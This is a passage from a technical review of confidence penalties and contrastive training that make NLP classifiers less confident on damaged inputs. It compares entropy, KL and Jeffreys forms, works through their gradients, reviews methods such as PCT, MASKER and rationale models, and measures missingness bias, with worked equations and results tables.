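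Feng and colleagues kept the formula but applied the entropy term to fragments instead of intact inputs, which changes its effect. On an intact input, training on the label raises the network's confidence and the penalty lowers it, so the output settles at a compromise that depends on λ. A fragment has no label in the loss, so only the penalty applies and the best output is an even split across the classes, however small λ is. The size of λ still matters because the same network processes both kinds of input, and a change that evens out its output on one can do the same on the other. The label term and the penalty also conflict directly when a fragment looks like an intact input, as a review cut down to "a brilliant film" would.

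### Three forms of the penalty

Maximising entropy is one of several ways to push an output p towards the uniform distribution u, which gives each of K labels the probability 1/K. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi compared three such methods.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, but it depends on which distribution comes first. With the model's output first, it is

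KL(p ‖ u) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/K)) = log K − H(p).

Since log K is a constant, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the entropy.

With the uniform distribution first, it is

KL(u ‖ p) = Σ (1/K) log((1/K) / pᵢ) = H(u, p) − log K,

where H(u, p) = −Σ (1/K) log pᵢ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output. Minimising H(u, p) therefore also pushes the output towards an even split. It amounts to training on the fragment with a label that is one part each of "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

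On intact inputs, this second form is label smoothing, which replaces the correct label q with the mixture (1 − ε)q + εu. The cross-entropy with that mixture is (1 − ε) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus ε times H(u, p). Dividing by (1 − ε) gives the ordinary loss plus λH(u, p), with λ = ε/(1 − ε). *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) shows that label smoothing and the confidence penalty belong to the same family of penalties.

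Adding the two divergences gives the Jeffreys divergence, which treats both distributions alike:

J(u ‖ p) = KL(u ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ u) = H(u, p) − H(p).

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi proposed this as a third form. In the loss, the three penalties on a fragment are −λH(p), +λH(u, p) and +λ(H(u, p) − H(p)). Each is smallest only when p = u.

Away from that point they rank outputs differently. Suppose the remaining words rule out one of three labels and leave the other two equally likely, so a good model outputs (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Its KL(p ‖ u) is 0.36, lower than the 0.46 of a model that outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). KL(u ‖ p) reverses the order, giving 0.91 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The cross-entropy form therefore heavily penalizes a model for ruling out any label, even when the text justifies it.

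The penalty can also use the dataset's label frequencies, π, as its target instead of the uniform distribution u, minimising H(π, p). Pereyra and colleagues tried something similar when they smoothed a language model's labels according to word frequency. *AOE* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, criticises uniform targets for shrinking the differences between labels. It instead uses a softened version of the model's own prediction as the target. This preserves the model's ranking of the labels, which helps if the model's preference is justified but does harm otherwise.

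The uniform target is especially crude for extractive question answering, because entropy is highest when every word in the paragraph is equally likely to start or end the answer. Words like "and" or "the" should get almost no probability, even when "Broncos" is missing from the question.

### How hard each form pushes

Training changes a network by following gradients, so a penalty can be large and still have little effect if its gradient is small. The place to look is the raw scores that go into the softmax, called logits and written zᵢ. If logit i rises slightly, the probability of label j changes at the rate

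∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same label and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

∂H(p)/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ)(log pⱼ + 1) = −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H(p)).

For the cross-entropy form, the derivative of log pⱼ is simply δᵢⱼ − pᵢ, so

∂H(u, p)/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ (1/K)(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ) = pᵢ − 1/K.

Training raises H(p) and lowers H(u, p), so both forms push down the logit of the favoured label.

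Suppose a fact-verification model reads a fragment and gives its three labels probabilities of 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. The entropy is 0.2686 and the logarithm of 0.94 is −0.0619, so the entropy gradient on the top logit is −0.94 × (−0.0619 + 0.2686) = −0.194. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.94 − 0.333 = 0.607, which pushes the logit down about three times as strongly.

If the model is even more overconfident and outputs 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the entropy is only 0.0158, and its gradient is −0.998 × (−0.0020 + 0.0158) = −0.014. The gradient is 14 times weaker than before, even though the model needs more correction. The gradient of the cross-entropy form rises slightly, to 0.998 − 0.333 = 0.665.

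The table shows the downward push on the top logit for these two outputs and two less confident ones, with λ = 1 and the remaining probability split evenly between the other labels.

| Confidence | Entropy | Push from maximising H(p) | Push from minimising H(u, p) | Push from the Jeffreys form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.089 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.136 |
| 0.60 | 0.950 | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.530 |
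| 0.94 | 0.269 | 0.194 | 0.607 | 0.801 |
| 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.665 | 0.678 |

Up to a confidence of about 0.6, the entropy and cross-entropy forms are nearly interchangeable. The entropy form's push peaks at a confidence of about 0.77 and then fades, because when one label has almost all the probability, a small change in the logits barely changes the distribution and therefore its entropy. The cross-entropy form, H(u, p), contains the logarithms of the small probabilities, which keep changing at a steady rate as the logits move apart.

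The entropy gradient also shrinks toward zero near the uniform distribution, where *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) found that a computer can round it to zero. This matters little because the output is already nearly uniform, which is what the penalty is meant to achieve.

An experiment on a much larger model shows the same difference. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, trained LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to forget facts it had memorised. They pushed its predictions towards those it makes when it can't see the question, and compared the two directions of the KL divergence with all other settings equal. At the start, the model gave the memorised token a probability above 0.99 in 77.2% of the places they checked. After nine rounds of training, that share had fallen to 18.8% with the model's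 output first, as in the entropy form, and to 0.9% with the target first, as in the cross-entropy form. Their target was not uniform and their aim was forgetting rather than calibration, but their proof that the gradient disappears at high confidence covers any target that gives every token some probability, including a uniform one.

The effect of a given weight also depends on the form of the penalty. For an intact input with three labels and λ = 0.1, the pull of the correct label balances the entropy penalty only at a confidence of about 99.99%, but balances H(u, p) at 94%. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi saw the entropy penalty fade when they trained RoBERTa with both penalties on intact CovidFact claims, and it was close to zero by the end of training.

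Some versions of the penalty switch off once the output is uncertain enough. Pereyra and colleagues also tried the penalty λ max(0, Γ − H(p)), which acts only while the entropy is below a threshold Γ. With three labels and a threshold of 0.95, an output of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would not be penalized, so a model could keep a moderate lean when a fragment justifies one. Pereyra and colleagues mostly left out the threshold because it made little difference to performance on their tasks. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses the same idea to make language models forget. It sets the threshold as a fraction of the maximum entropy, so that training leaves a token alone once the model is uncertain enough about it. Below the threshold, the gradient is still that of the entropy, so the weakness at high confidence remains.

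*Unsure but Certain* (2026) describes a more selective penalty for language models. It multiplies the model's largest probability, p, by a weight that is high only when a detector flags the input as corrupted and the model gives the correct token a low probability. This spares justified confidence, but it requires knowing the correct token during training. The penalty's gradient also shrinks faster than the entropy's as confidence rises. If the weight stays fixed, the gradient on the top logit is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.056 at a confidence of 0.94 and 0.002 at 0.998.

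### What the penalty did in 2018

Feng and colleagues used the entropy form of the penalty on models that were already confident, where its gradient is weakest, but it still changed the models' behaviour. After the extra training, they ran input reduction again and showed the new fragments to crowd workers.

| Dataset | Accuracy on intact inputs (%) | Mean length of fragments (words) | People's score on fragments |
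|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

Accuracy on intact inputs barely changed, but Feng and colleagues did not report calibration on those inputs. The fragments became longer on all three datasets, and many became more sensible. Before the penalty, the question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was reduced to "did". Afterward, it was reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", and confidence on the fragment fell from 0.91 to 0.52. The fragment of "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" changed from "Who the defeat the" to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game".

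People scored 20 points higher on the new SQuAD fragments and 11 points higher on the new VQA fragments, but still far below their scores on the original questions. The gain on SNLI was two points, which is small for a test on 200 examples, and people did slightly worse than before on hypotheses labeled "neutral".

A longer fragment shows that the answer now depends on more of the text. It doesn't show that the model has become less confident, because input reduction uses only the label with the highest probability. In the SNLI example about dancing, the fragment grew from "dancing" to "two man dancing" while confidence rose from 0.706 to 0.717. Unlike "dancing", the longer fragment justifies the answer "contradiction". Feng and colleagues didn't report average confidence on the fragments after training, though the penalty was supposed to reduce it.

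We also can't tell from length whether the right words survive. If a model splits its probability almost evenly on short texts, any small disturbance can change its answer and stop the search, whichever words are left. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi checked this on CovidFact, where the key word of each claim is known. They trained RoBERTa with each form of the penalty on reduced claims, then counted how often the key word survived input reduction among the claims the model classified correctly.

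| Penalty on reduced claims | Mean length of fragments (tokens) | Fragments that keep the key word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 49.5 |
| Maximise H(p) | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| Minimise H(u, p) | 6.1 | 44.7 |
| Jeffreys form | 7.2 | 36.5 |

The Jeffreys form left the longest fragments, and they contained the key word least often. Maximising entropy did best even though its gradient is the weakest at high confidence, possibly because the penalty seems to have been applied throughout training rather than added to a finished model. Outputs start near the uniform distribution, so the penalty could act before the model became overconfident. The weights also differed, at 0.05 for the entropy form and 0.5 for the other two. Each percentage comes from only about 330 claims in one dataset. The gradients alone are therefore not enough to choose between the forms.

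Feng and colleagues also applied the same penalty to fragments of the same lengths with randomly chosen words. Accuracy didn't improve, and input reduction still produced fragments as short as before, so the gain can't be explained just by the model learning to be less confident on short questions. But the input reduction test favours the original method, because it uses the same kind of search that produced that method's training fragments.

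### Rejecting damaged text instead

An undecided output is only useful if someone acts on it. Gupta and colleagues wanted RoBERTa to recognise meaningless text and reject it, and they compared three ways of doing so:

- **Confidence threshold.** The model stays as it is, apart from temperature scaling, a correction that divides all its logits by the same number. It rejects any input on which its confidence is below a set level.
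- **Entropy penalty with a threshold.** The model trains further with the entropy term on damaged text, then uses a threshold in the same way.
- **An extra class.** The model gains one more label, "invalid", and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on damaged texts that carry this label.

For the two methods that need further training, Gupta and colleagues took half of the training examples and damaged each in all nine ways. They used held-out training data to choose the thresholds that rejected the most damaged text without lowering accuracy on intact text by more than about three points. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on intact text, then the share of damaged texts the method rejected, both in percent.

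| Dataset | Original accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy penalty and threshold | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 / 36.82 | 88.24 / 99.43 | 88.73 / 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

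A threshold alone fails because, without the entropy penalty, the model is almost as confident on damaged text as on intact text. This is especially true on QQP, where the threshold catches only 29% of the damaged examples. With the penalty, the same kind of threshold catches 89% or more on every dataset. Accuracy on intact text falls by between 0.4 and 1.4 points, a drop that did not appear in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

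The extra class caught more of the damaged text than any other method on all five datasets, and it was more accurate than the entropy penalty on three. The gradients may explain why. When the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.998 on a text marked "invalid", the gradient pushing down that label's logit is 0.998, compared with 0.014 for the entropy term. The entropy penalty might have come closer in the form H(u, p), but Gupta and colleagues didn't try it.

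Other researchers have reached similar results with inputs that are undamaged but unlike the training data. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) reports that an extra class, trained on images and text from unrelated categories, often detects unfamiliar inputs better than more complicated methods. Adding a class to a finished model can be awkward, though. In a study of plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a new class disrupts what a fine-tuned network has learned, so the researchers restarted from an earlier stage of training. A penalty avoids adding a class, but when Gupta and colleagues did add one to a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the model lost at most two points of accuracy.

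Training on damaged text can also stop a model from learning. When Gupta and colleagues used too many examples made by deleting or replacing low-scoring words, the model sometimes gave every input the same label. Using fewer of these examples solved the problem.

A milder version of this may have gone unnoticed in *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), which trained RoBERTa on MNLI while maximising entropy on one shuffled copy of each example. It then tested each sentence pair in up to 100 random word orders and counted the pairs for which at least one order produced the correct label. That share fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact text rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. If the model had guessed independently for each order, it would almost always have hit the correct label at least once, and the share would have stayed near 100%. A share close to one third, which also appeared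 on the six other test sets, suggests that the model gave nearly all shuffled text the same label. This does no harm if the model gives that label a probability just above 33%, but the count of correct labels doesn't show how high the probability was.

The high rejection rates in Gupta and colleagues' table are for text that mostly looks broken. But deleting an important word can leave good English, as when "a brilliant film" becomes "a film". A model with an extra class for damaged text must classify "a film" as either damaged or intact, and it can't tell which from the words alone. The entropy penalty only trains the model to be undecided about sentiment, which is appropriate whether or not a word was deleted, because "a film" expresses no opinion.

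## How can training tell important words from unimportant ones?

An entropy penalty lowers confidence on every damaged text, whether the review "a brilliant film" has lost "brilliant" or only "a". In 2018, Feng and colleagues applied the penalty to the text left after deleting the words with the lowest importance scores. If the scores are right, this text still contains the important words, and the penalty lowers confidence where it should stay high. The penalty helps only where the scores are wrong, as they were for "Broncos".

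### Pathological Contrastive Training

Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, proposed a loss that treats deleting important words differently from deleting unimportant ones. They first demonstrated the problem on AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, with an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. They deleted up to 15 words from each article, starting with either the highest or the lowest gradient scores. The distribution of the model's confidence was almost the same in both cases. Even without the 15 most important words, its confidence was above 0.8 for most articles.

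Zhan and colleagues explain this by *representation collapse*. A classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer computes the label scores from it. They argue that a text without its important words gets nearly the same representation as one without unimportant words, so the final layer can't score them very differently. In their example, a review calls a film "wry and engrossing" despite its "rough edges". In a two-dimensional plot of BERT's representations, the versions without "wry" and "rough" lie among the others, and BERT's confidence is at least 97% on nearly all of them.

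This is thin evidence that collapse *causes* the problem. The plots show single sentences, and t-SNE, the technique behind them, distorts distances. Similar representations and similar confidences are also close to being the same observation, since the final layer computes one from the other. But the idea does suggest where training could intervene, and their method, Pathological Contrastive Training (PCT), acts on the representation:

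1. For each training text, compute the gradient of the correct label's output with respect to each word's embedding. The tenth of the words with the highest scores count as important, and the tenth with the lowest as unimportant.
2. Delete the important words one after another, keeping every shortened version. These versions form the negative set.
3. Do the same with the unimportant words. These versions and the original text form the positive set.
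4. Train the network to give similar representations to texts in the same set and different representations to texts in different sets.

For a text p in a set S, the contrastive loss is

L_con = −log [ Σ exp(sim(p, j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(p, k)/τ) ].

The upper sum runs over the other texts j in S, and the lower one over all texts k outside S. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how much differences in similarity count. With one text inside the set and one outside, the loss reduces to (sim(p, k) − sim(p, j))/τ. Suppose τ is 0.7 and the original review has a similarity of 0.99 to the version without "a" and 0.98 to the version without "brilliant". The loss is then −0.01. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.20, the loss falls to −1.13.

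The full training loss is

L = L_sup + α L_con,

where L_sup is the usual cross-entropy on intact text and α is the penalty weight, which costs accuracy if it is too large.

The contrastive term contains neither labels nor confidence. It pushes the review without "brilliant" away from the original but doesn't push the output towards an even split, so the representation could end up where the final layer confidently answers "negative". One of Zhan and colleagues' examples is "leigh's film is full of memorable performances from top to bottom". An ordinary BERT changed its answer to "negative" only after seven deletions. After PCT, it did so once "memorable" and "performances" had been deleted. The remaining words give no reason to answer "negative", so the change is harmless at 51% confidence but an error at 90%.

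The texts outside the set also include every other text in the batch and the shortened versions of those texts. The loss therefore also pushes two positive reviews apart, which doesn't help separate important words from unimportant ones.

### What PCT changed

Zhan and colleagues tested TextCNN (which detects short phrases), the LSTM, BERT, and DistilBERT (a version of BERT with 40% fewer parameters). They used AG News, single sentences from film reviews (MR), and longer film reviews (IMDB), and cut every text to 64 tokens. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, the entropy penalty, and PCT, in that order. The last two columns show how far confidence fell when the researchers deleted the most or least important tenth of the words, as ranked by the model's own gradients.

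| Model | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Confidence, intact text | Fall without important words | Fall without unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | AG News | 89.5 / 89.6 / 92.2 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| TextCNN | MR | 79.0 / 78.8 / 79.7 | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.03 / 0.04 |
| TextCNN | IMDB | 75.3 / 77.8 / 77.9 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.04 |
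| LSTM | AG News | 91.6 / 90.8 / 92.1 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.19 |
| LSTM | MR | 79.6 / 80.0 / 80.4 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.04 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 78.1 / 75.7 / 77.8 | 0.84 / 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.05 / −0.04 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.07 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | 94.5 / 94.6 / 93.6 | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
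| DistilBERT | MR | 84.6 / 85.7 / 85.1 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 82.3 / 82.4 / 82.4 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| BERT | AG News | 95.2 / 94.6 / 94.9 | 0.98 / 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.04 |
| BERT | MR | 86.4 / 86.4 / 86.4 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
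| BERT | IMDB | 84.3 / 83.8 / 83.8 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.03 |

PCT made important words matter more in all twelve cases. On average, confidence fell by 0.12 when those words were missing, compared with 0.04 after ordinary training and 0.05 with the entropy penalty. The entropy penalty may have been a weak baseline because its weight of 0.001 came from Feng and colleagues, who used a separate optimiser for each term of the loss.

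The method was less successful at keeping confidence steady when unimportant words were removed. The average drop in confidence grew from 0.02 to 0.05. In an experiment with TextCNN on MR, when the only shortened texts used in training were those missing important words, removing important words lowered confidence by 0.12, up from 0.08, but removing unimportant words also lowered it by 0.06, up from 0.04. Adding texts missing unimportant words brought the drop for unimportant words back to 0.04.

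PCT changed BERT the least. On AG News, the ordinary BERT model's answer changed only after an average of 34.0 words had been removed, starting with the most important. After PCT, the average was 33.5. For the LSTM, it fell from 26.6 to 17.7.

Accuracy rose by half a point on average, mostly because TextCNN improved by more than two points on two datasets. BERT lost between 0.03 and 0.52 points on each dataset, and DistilBERT lost 0.9 on AG News. High confidence on intact text, which Zhan and colleagues count as a good sign, can be overconfidence. The ordinary BERT was almost 100% confident on IMDB but right only 84% of the time. PCT lowered its confidence to 91% and brought average confidence closer to accuracy for BERT and DistilBERT on all three datasets. On MR, however, TextCNN's confidence rose from 83% to 92%, although its accuracy was only 80%.

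### How much does a fall in confidence prove?

DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the fall in confidence when the important words are deleted, and sufficiency as the fall when *only* the important words remain. Zhan and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the fall after deleting the least important tenth of the words, which is a much milder test. Both of DeYoung and colleagues' measures depend on how many words count as important, so they also average each one over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Losing any words can lower confidence, so it is useful to compare the results with random deletions. For one BERT-based model on film reviews, the best of three methods for scoring importance had an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for random scores.

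A bigger fall in the probability of the original answer isn't always better, because comprehensiveness is highest when that probability drops to zero, and the model is then certain of some other answer.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily a model can score well without any real improvement. They trained a second BERT to recognise whether a text was intact, had lost its important words, or consisted only of them. They kept the model's output on intact text, but set the probability of the original answer to zero when the important words were missing. This raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlighted words on intact text. For words highlighted at random, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65.

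PCT trains on texts damaged in the same way as its test texts, so a network could partly learn this trick, for instance by recognising sentences that lack adjectives. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the gains for BERT are far smaller than Hsia and colleagues' inflated scores. The results are also hard to interpret because the deleted words are chosen using each model's own gradients. After PCT, confidence may fall further because the model relies more on important words, or because its gradients now better identify the words it already relied on.

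### Keeping the keywords and removing the context

A model can also be too confident because an important word is *present*. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise texts about the company Apple from the word "apple". It may then classify "I ate an apple this morning" as being about the company and miss a text about Tim Cook that doesn't name Apple. The MASKER method adds two terms to the usual loss.

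Moon and colleagues use two training terms. The first is a confidence penalty on degraded inputs. It masks each non-keyword with 90% probability, keeps the keywords, and moves the output towards equal probabilities by minimizing KL(u ‖ p), which still gives a strong gradient when the model is very confident. The second masks each keyword with 50% probability and trains the network to reconstruct it from the surrounding words, so the network has to learn which contexts go with a keyword such as "Apple". Moon and colleagues also tried training on the masked texts with their original labels, but reconstruction worked better.

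PCT and MASKER train a model in opposite ways on some texts. If a review is reduced to the single word "astonishing", PCT treats the missing words as unimportant and keeps the representation close to that of the full review, while MASKER penalises confidence. Which is better depends on the texts the model will be used on. Within a dataset of film reviews, "astonishing" alone is good evidence of a positive review, but a single keyword is weaker evidence when texts may come from elsewhere. For example, "apple" alone may not refer to the company.

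Moon and colleagues therefore tested whether confidence could separate ordinary texts from foreign ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary text gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one, so guessing gives 50%. They trained BERT on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, and used film-review sentences from SST-2 as foreign texts. MASKER raised AUROC from 87.0% to 98.6%. This was BERT's largest gain among ten pairs of datasets, and the average gain was 4.8 points. Accuracy on intact text barely changed.

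Moon and colleagues also measured how much accuracy BERT lost when it moved to a new dataset. After training on reviews of fine food, it was 19.2 points less accurate on IMDB film reviews than on food reviews. With MASKER, the gap was 10.9 points. Most of this reduction came from replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, which lets a model reject all of them. This change alone cut the gap to 12.2 points, but partly by lowering accuracy on food reviews from 96.5% to 93.5%. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 77.3% to 81.3%. The full method reached 85.6% on film reviews and restored the 96.5% on food reviews, so the two extra terms did help.

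### Scoring what the important words leave behind

Some classifiers also output a *rationale*, the words meant to justify the answer. In the simplest design, one network selects the rationale and another predicts the label from it alone. The two can learn a useless code, in which the first network selects a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) adds a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the text outside the rationale. The selector does better in training when this third network does badly, so it has to include all the words that reveal the label. If it selected only a comma, the third network could predict the label from the rest of the review.

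Because the third network is trained on complements, it can estimate how much evidence they still contain. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, may be unsure about such text only because it wasn't trained on anything like it. The third network's output could therefore replace equal probabilities as the target for an ordinary classifier's confidence on damaged text. This would need care because the selection of words can itself reveal the label, as it did when the number of words kept in a claim depended on the first model's prediction.

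Predicting from rationales tends to lower accuracy. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) rebuilt the three-network design with BERT-size models. On INAS, a dataset of scientific abstracts about invasive species, the rebuilt design had an F1 score, here a measure of classification quality, of 0.703, compared with 0.776 for an ordinary classifier. On film reviews, it scored 0.955, compared with 0.965 for the ordinary classifier.

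Their own method uses one network and trains the classifier only on intact text. The network reads a text and outputs its answer, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each word and label. The scores are used to make two altered texts, one that fades out everything except the rationale and one that fades out the rationale. The loss is small when the network predicts the correct label from the first and gives that label a low probability on the second. Because the loss uses a threshold, that probability doesn't have to reach zero.

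The loss on the altered texts changes the word scores but doesn't train the network to classify those texts differently. It can still affect classification indirectly, because the same network produces the scores and the answers, but performance held up. F1 was 0.777 on INAS and 0.975 on film reviews, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains to variation between training runs. Comprehensiveness on film reviews was 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.827 for six methods that explain a finished classifier. These comprehensiveness figures are averages over deleting 5% to 95% of the words, so they aren't comparable with those for PCT.

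Because Brinner and Zarrieß's method protects the classifier in this way, it also leaves the classifier's faults uncorrected. It searches for the words that already affect confidence, whereas PCT changes how confidence responds to a given set of words. If a classifier stays 98% confident whichever words are deleted, there is no good rationale for the method to find.

### Who decides which words are important?

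PCT takes its word scores from the model it is meant to correct. For the question about where the Broncos practised, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. PCT would put the question without "Broncos" into the positive set and train the network to represent it like the original, which would reinforce the mistake.

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, reduce this dependence by also using correct labels. Without deleting any words, they compare a text the model got wrong with one it got right, and penalize the model if confidence multiplied by the strength of the word scores is higher for the text it got wrong. BERT's ECE (multiplied by 100) on intact SNLI text fell from 2.54 to 1.11, with no loss of accuracy. The word scores still come from the model, and Li, Hu and Chen acknowledge that the scores' reliability limits the method.

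Using word-importance scores from outside the model being trained avoids the circularity of relying on its own judgment. Moon and colleagues compared three ways of choosing ten keywords per class for MASKER: at random, by how typical a word is of one class in the dataset (TF-IDF), and by how much attention an already trained BERT pays to it. In the detection test, they trained BERT on a quarter of the 50 product categories in a set of Amazon reviews and treated the rest as foreign.

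| Keywords | Added terms | Detecting foreign Amazon reviews (AUROC, %) | Accuracy on film reviews after training on food reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Random | Reconstruction | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Random | Penalty | 81.5 | 84.6 |
| TF-IDF | Reconstruction | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| TF-IDF | Penalty | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| Attention | Reconstruction | 83.3 | 79.3 |
| Attention | Penalty | 82.6 | 82.1 |
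| Attention | Both | 85.5 | 85.6 |

With the penalty alone, TF-IDF did as well as attention at detection and better on film reviews. Even random keywords came within about a point of the best result in each test. Much of the penalty's benefit here therefore seems to come from training on texts that have lost most of their words, regardless of which words remain. Attention helped more with reconstruction, but only in the detection test. The full method did best in both tests, but its advantage may come from combining the two terms rather than from attention, since the comparison doesn't include both terms with random or TF-IDF keywords.

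A score can be wrong even if it doesn't depend on the model. TF-IDF, for example, selected "305" and "forerunner" as keywords for the Amazon reviews. It finds words that are typical of a class in one dataset, and some of those words reflect accidental patterns that training should discourage.

Human rationales, the text that annotators mark as evidence for a label, can replace the gradient in training and come closer to what a reader would call important. One can delete the marked text and require the classifier to be less confident on what remains than on the original. Besides the cost of annotation, the main difficulty is that people often mark only enough evidence to justify the label, so the penalty could punish confidence that the remaining text still justifies. DeYoung and colleagues had to collect fuller annotations for parts of several test sets. Instructions also affect what people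 mark. In e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with human rationales, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction but were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair.

Human rationales also don't show which words a particular model uses. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa and found that human rationales don't necessarily score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and that the scores depend on the model. Similarly, in Brinner and Zarrieß's experiments on INAS, a network trained to imitate human rationales agreed better with annotators than their self-taught one, but scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.396 against 0.697). This mismatch between human rationales and the words a model uses is useful for testing a classifier. If confidence stays high after someone deletes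 all the evidence people can find, the classifier either relies on something people don't see or is overconfident. Training a second classifier on the remaining text, as Kruengkrai and Yamagishi did with reduced claims, would help tell which.

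## What can be done when missing words push a model towards one class?

The methods so far mostly target a model's confidence on damaged text, but damage can also push the model's answers towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show this with brain scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their image classifier correctly answers "tumour" for an intact scan. When they black out patches away from the tumour, leaving it visible, the classifier answers "healthy". Over many scans, the wrong answers are concentrated on "healthy".

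Jain, Salman and colleagues called this fault "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They found that blacking out pixels pushes an image classifier towards classes unrelated to the picture and makes it worse at using the part of the picture that remains.

If a model leans towards one class when words are missing, the lean distorts any importance score based on removing words. Suppose masking any word lowers a sentiment model's probability of "positive" by 0.05. In a positive review, even the word "a" then has a leave-one-out importance of 0.05. In a negative review, where the model's answer is "negative", the same word scores −0.05. Both scores come from the masking, not from the word itself. Jain and colleagues found that the lean made explanations from LIME, a popular method based on removing parts of the input, indistinguishable from random ones.

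### Measuring the lean

To measure missingness bias, one counts the model's answers twice. Let p(y) be the share of ordinary inputs to which the model gives the label y, and q(y) the share of degraded inputs. The bias is the KL divergence between the two:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), summed over all labels y.

In the standard version, the experimenter removes each part of the input at random with a fixed probability. The bias is 0 if the model gives each label as often as it did before the removal.

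Take a sentiment model that calls half of all intact reviews positive. After random deletions, it calls 80% of them positive. The bias is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. Other shifts from an even split give these values:

| Share "positive" on degraded reviews | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0.693 |

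The value also depends on the starting point. A shift from 50% to 90% gives 0.368, but a shift from 90% to 50% gives 0.511, because the second shift moves answers to a label that was rare. Values from datasets with different class frequencies are therefore hard to compare.

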